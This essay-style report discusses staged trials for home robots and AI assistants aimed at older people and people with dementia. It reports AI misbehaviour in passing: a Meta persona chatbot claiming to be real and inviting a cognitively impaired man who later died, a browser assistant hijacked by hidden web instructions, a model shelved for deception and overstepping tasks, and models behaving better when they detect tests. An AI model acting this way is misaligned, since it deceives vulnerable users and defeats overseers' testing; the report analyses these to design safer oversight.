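The team should continue to count falls after removing the robot. A woman who has relied on the robot to pick things up for six months may bend down for her spectacles on the first morning without it and fall. If the trial ends when the robot is removed, nobody will record that fall as an adverse event. The team could phone each home the next day, visit after a week and count falls for another month. Across the twenty homes, that month would add 600 days of observation and could reveal whether taking the robot away had made anyone less safe.

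## How general-purpose AI reaches vulnerable people, and what the templates would change

An exit plan protects people only if they are in a trial. Many older and disabled people will first use advanced AI as customers, through a household robot that a relative orders online or a chatbot already on their phone. These products are general-purpose, meaning they are built for many different jobs. Companies release them in steps, but seldom design a step for people who may not notice when the product makes a mistake.

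### Humanoid robots in ordinary homes

GigaAI, a robotics company in Wuhan, plans to lend a wheeled, two-armed robot called the SeeLight S1 to 100 households for free. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that the company will choose homes with "diverse family structures", give users guidance and a way to send feedback, and collect data with their informed consent. The company received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to join. One came from a couple, both 75 and living without help, who hoped the robot would do the housework, remind them to take their medication and chat with them.

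In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), the company's chief scientist said that it intends to include older people and that the robot continues learning through use. In June the company had not released the full details of the trial, and accounts of its schedule conflict. Shen and Du report that 100 robots were already in household testing and that the trial would open to ordinary households in the third quarter of 2026. Humanoid Guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* reports that the first 100 robots go to employees' homes and that the free placements are due in the first half of 2027.

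Whichever date is right, the trial may come too late to determine whether the robot is released. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*, the company already had about 100 orders and planned mass delivery in the third quarter. It also planned to launch a successor that quarter, the S2, with a smaller base and arms that reach further. Evidence about how the S1 moves around an older person would apply only partly to the S2.

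Figure, a Californian company, has published results from testing its humanoid robot in real homes, but no results from people living in them. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested Helix 2.5, the learned software that controls the robot, on clearing up toys, folding towels and making beds. The robot had practised these chores elsewhere, but the company had collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the software for them.

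*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. It succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts with beds, 62 per cent with towels and 40 per cent with toys. Figure gave no credit for partial success, so an attempt failed if one toy out of 13 to 15 stayed out of the basket. A robot that put away each toy 94 per cent of the time would finish the whole job only about 40 per cent of the time. The strict scoring suits people who walk unsteadily, because they could trip over a single toy left on the floor.

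If a person had to intervene for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. This is a stricter test than MoveCare's success rate, which left out cancelled tasks. But a near collision and a misplaced pillow both count as failures, so the total of 183 doesn't show how many could have hurt somebody. A home trial would need to count safety interventions separately.

1X, another humanoid company, is selling its robot directly to households. Its *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers reserved 10,000 NEO robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. The company gave its staff priority for new robots so they could test them at home, and it promised to ship the first customers' robots in 2026. Employees are a sensible first group because they know the machine and can describe faults precisely. However, they may find it hard to refuse their employer, and few will be frail.

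According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the company's household robot works autonomously by default. If the robot does not know a chore, the owner can book a remote expert to guide it while it learns. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive expected these operators to do most of the work at first and said that buyers would have to agree to let them see inside their homes. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

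Buyers have some control over this. They can set no-go zones and have the people in the picture blurred. An operator connects only with permission and at an agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). These are good privacy controls, but blurring could make it harder for an operator to see that someone beside the robot has lost their balance. Supervision also depends on how hard the chore is, whereas in a staged trial somebody would watch because the robot was new to the home or the person in it was frail.

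| | Who is exposed | Who supervises | What the company has announced about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaAI | Varied households, including some with older people and children | Guidance and a feedback channel | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Figure | Rented homes, with no residents enrolled | People who could intervene | A safety intervention ended that attempt |
| 1X | Employees, then paying customers | Remote experts, for chores that the owner books | Owners can block remote control; the product page gives no condition for halting every robot |

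Consumer law seldom requires the companies to publish stopping rules, so they may have internal ones. But a daughter who orders a robot for her father cannot judge a rule she has not seen. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X hopes eventually to help elderly parents and disabled people, but admits that these uses are still being refined. The product page does not specify who should avoid the robot in the meantime. It lists a padded body and covered joints, which reduce the harm from a blow, and a low score on a measure of head injury. As O'Brien points out, a humanoid can also fall, which is dangerous for anyone nearby who cannot move away quickly.

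### A supervised chatbot and an unsupervised one

Chatbots reach far more people than robots do, and at least one has been tested in a randomised trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental health problems. The researchers enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it.

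That is a large difference, although some of it may be because one group got attention and the other got nothing. Staff reviewed the messages after the chatbot had sent them. They stepped in 15 times out of concern for a participant's safety, for example when somebody expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

At the same rate, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the staff who checked it, and its result does not apply to the same software without them. It was also not a trial for people with dementia, who may be unable to report their symptoms accurately or recognise bad advice.

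Reuters reported a death in August 2025 that involved a chatbot with no such staff. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey, who had cognitive difficulties after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, was exchanging flirtatious messages with Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The chatbot repeatedly claimed to be real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. His family tried to keep him at home, but he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and died three days later.

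The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. The notice could help only if he kept it in mind while a seemingly affectionate woman insisted that she was real, and his stroke had probably made that difficult. Reuters also found that Meta's internal rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting, so testing whether the chatbot followed those rules would not have prevented the invitation.

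One case cannshow how often such harm occurs, and this man might have gone out and fallen on another night for some other reason. But the invitation came from a persona that Meta offered to many people, so the company had reason to check every copy at once.

### How AI developers release a model in steps

The largest AI developers usually begin with internal testing, in which staff and outside experts look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They may then offer the model or a new feature to a limited group before releasing it to everyone. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months with the largest last.

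Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome, an assistant that can click and type in a web browser, came closer to a staged field trial. In August 2025 the company gave it to 1,000 Max plan subscribers and blocked it from some categories of website, including financial services. In tests, instructions hidden in web pages and emails had hijacked the assistant 23.6 per cent of the time without new protections and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic wanted to bring that rate much closer to zero before a wide release.

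The pilot limited both the number of users and where the assistant could act. Its first users paid for an expensive plan and volunteered to try an unfinished tool, so they were probably better than most people at spotting a strange purchase. When a company expands access from such a group to the general public, people with dementia can all get the tool on the same day. A limited release would protect them better if it had a later stage for people who have trouble noticing mistakes.

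In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. The company had planned to release it in October, but the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

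This was a real check on release, and the company accepted a delay to its flagship product. Stopping then also disrupted users little, because nobody had come to depend on the model. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. In a staged field trial, somebody outside the company would also have to agree.

The alignment tests matter for people with dementia because they are less likely to notice deception. A model that passes the tests could still be unsuitable. For example, an honest assistant that stays within its task could confuse someone with dementia by giving her six options when she asks what to have for lunch.

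### A defined use and a comparison group

Suppose a company wants to offer its general assistant to people with dementia on a kitchen tablet. The assistant answers questions, keeps a calendar, sends messages and buys things online. It remembers what each person tells it, and the company replaces the underlying model every two or three months.

A medical device trial would begin by defining what the assistant is for, for example helping someone with mild dementia keep appointments and prepare simple meals, with a carer visiting every day. The company would then have to measure missed appointments and meals, which are harder to improve than the number of conversations. An ethics committee would see the plan in advance and would probably ask what the assistant does if someone believes it is a person.

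People will ask the assistant questions outside the purpose the company defined for it. A woman who asks when her appointment is may go on to ask where her husband is, although he died four years ago. The trial team needs to find out what participants ask and test the assistant on those questions too.

A comparison group is especially useful here because people with dementia get lost, lose money and become lonelier even when they have no AI assistant. The team could give half of the participants the same tablet with only a calendar and video calls. Suppose 10 per cent of that group have a serious episode within six months, such as being defrauded or getting lost outdoors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 20 per cent, the trial would need about 200 people in each group. The total of about 400 is nearly twice the size of Therabot's trial, but a large AI company could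 easily afford it.

The device template is poorly suited to a model that changes during the trial. A six-month trial would include at least two models, and the company might have withdrawn both before the results appeared.

The team could keep the limits on the assistant fixed and check each new model before participants get it. They could write a few hundred test conversations with people who have dementia and their carers. In one, a person asks the same question nine times in an hour. In another, a man insists on leaving to collect his daughter from school, although she is now fifty. A new model that passed would go to a few homes first. These checks could catch many of the most important failures, but a model that behaved very differently would still need another randomised trial.

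### A bounded area and a switch for every copy

A trial can limit what an assistant may do and discuss, just as a driverless car trial limits the car to certain roads and hours. For example, the rules might let it message only four named relatives and spend at most 20 dollars a week, and forbid it to claim to be human or propose a meeting.

Engineers can enforce some of these limits outside the model. If the payment software rejects any order above 20 dollars, the limit holds whatever is said in the conversation, like the fetching robot's fixed stop. Limits on conversation are weaker, because software has to recognise a proposal to meet however somebody phrases it. A company should therefore rely on limits outside the model for money, messages and door locks, and assume that its limits on conversation will sometimes fail.

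The power to suspend a whole fleet is even more useful for chatbots than for cars. A company can disable a feature in every home within minutes, and OpenAI's reversal of its flattering GPT-4o update took about a day. The assistant would need a fallback, such as the plain calendar, so that people who depend on its reminders still get them during a suspension. An authority like the California DMV would also need the power to suspend it, since at present the company that earns money from a chatbot usually makes that decision.

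Road regulators learn about harm mostly from crashes, which leave damage and witnesses. A conversation with an AI system can harm someone who appears to be a satisfied customer. Before the man in New Jersey left home, his usage record would have shown frequent visits and affectionate messages. If his family had not looked at his phone, his death would probably have been recorded as an ordinary fall.

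A trial team therefore has to look for harm instead of waiting for reports. It could ask carers each week about unexplained purchases, new secrets and plans to travel, and compare their answers with the logs. With the participant's consent, someone could also read conversations that mention money, medicine or leaving the house. This would be intrusive, so the team should agree beforehand with the participant what a relative may see.

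### Knowing the people who use it

Assistive robotics researchers visit people at home and notice things that logs don't record. In a study of the kitchen assistant, a researcher who came every Thursday might see a packed suitcase by the door. She could also learn that a man had stopped calling his sister because the assistant always answers.

These studies are too small to find rare harms, but they are the best way to learn which harms a larger study should count. A team that skipped them and started with 400 participants might count missed appointments but never ask about the sister.

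The following plan for the kitchen assistant draws on all three templates.

| Participants | What the assistant may do | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people with mild dementia at a day centre | Answer questions and keep a calendar | A researcher sits with each person |
| 20 people at home who live with someone | Also message four named contacts | Staff read every conversation the same day and visit weekly |
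| 400 people, half of them with the simpler tablet | The same | Software flags conversations, staff read those and a random sample, and an independent committee reviews the results |
| A wider group, including more people who live alone | Also make small purchases that a carer approves | The same, with an outside authority able to suspend the service |

Message review becomes the bottleneck as the number of users grows. If each person exchanges 40 messages a day with the assistant, twenty homes produce 800, which a reviewer who reads 400 an hour can finish in two hours. The 200 people with the assistant in the larger trial would produce 8,000 messages a day, or 20 hours of reading, and a million users would require 100,000 hours of reading a day.

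At some point, software will have to read most of the conversations in place of staff, and that reduces supervision even if nothing else changes. The team should test the software during the twenty-home stage, while staff still read everything and can see what the software misses. Dangerous conversations will be rare in so few homes, so the team can add invented ones, much as the FDA suggests feeding false glucose readings to an artificial pancreas.

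None of the templates was designed for systems that can recognise a test, as some AI models can. In September 2025 OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that models sometimes reasoned about whether they were being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they concluded that they were. Good behaviour in a supervised stage is therefore weaker evidence about a capable model than about a robot that fetches objects. This is another reason to put firm limits outside the model and to keep reading a sample of real conversations after the trial ends.

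### The case for releasing sooner

Staged trials make people wait, including some who have no other help. O'Brien describes a worsening shortage of home care aides in the United States, with low pay and high turnover, just as the oldest baby boomers turn 80. Brenda Marquis turned to robots because she could not find enough carers. A slow robot this year may help the 75-year-old couple in Wuhan more than an excellent one in 2030.

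Developers also argue that some things can be learned only from use. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told NVIDIA that for robots to be careful around a pet or hold a door for an elderly person, "they have to live and learn among us". A laboratory cannot reproduce the variety of pets, rugs and walking frames that a robot would meet in people's homes. The argument is stronger for chatbots, because people with dementia can already use general assistants that nobody has tested with them. During a two-year trial of a safer version, they would be left with the ordinary one.

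Current household robots meet little of the need for care. Shen and Du mention user reports that robots took more than five minutes to tidy four books and over ten to fold one piece of clothing, and sometimes spilled water when picking up a mug. A robot that spills water doesn't help a carer who has to clean up after it, and a wet floor is dangerous for someone who lives alone.

Figure's results also weaken the claim that robots must learn in the homes of the people they will serve. Helix 2.5, which first learned from a large collection of human behaviour, completed 56 per cent of attempts. A version with the same training on the three chores but without that earlier learning completed 8 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from training done before the robot entered any of the 30 homes. Succeeding at the other 44 per cent may well require practice in real homes, but employees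 and fit volunteers can provide a lot of that practice before frail people do.

The Robot Report calls homes "perhaps the worst possible environment for an early-stage robot" and suggests that 1X concentrate on remote operation, including in eldercare. That could bring help sooner, because a human operator already knows how to do household tasks such as putting away a cup. It would still need enough operators, a reliable connection and a household willing to let a stranger look through the robot's cameras.

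The argument about people who already use untested chatbots is the hardest to answer, and it supports protecting them now, in the products they have. A company does not need a randomised trial to stop its chatbot from claiming to be human or inviting a user to an address. The company could also let a person with early dementia choose a spending limit and a trusted contact while she still has the capacity to decide.

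Selling an assistant as suitable for people with dementia is a different step, because it changes what families do. A son who would not leave his mother alone with an ordinary chatbot might do so with one whose maker recommends it for people like her. The company should have to show in a trial that the assistant deserves that trust, though it need not hold back every function until all the testing is finished. After the twenty-home stage, it could offer the calendar and reminders to people who live with someone, but keep purchases and travel bookings switched off until the larger trial has shown how often people get lost or lose money.
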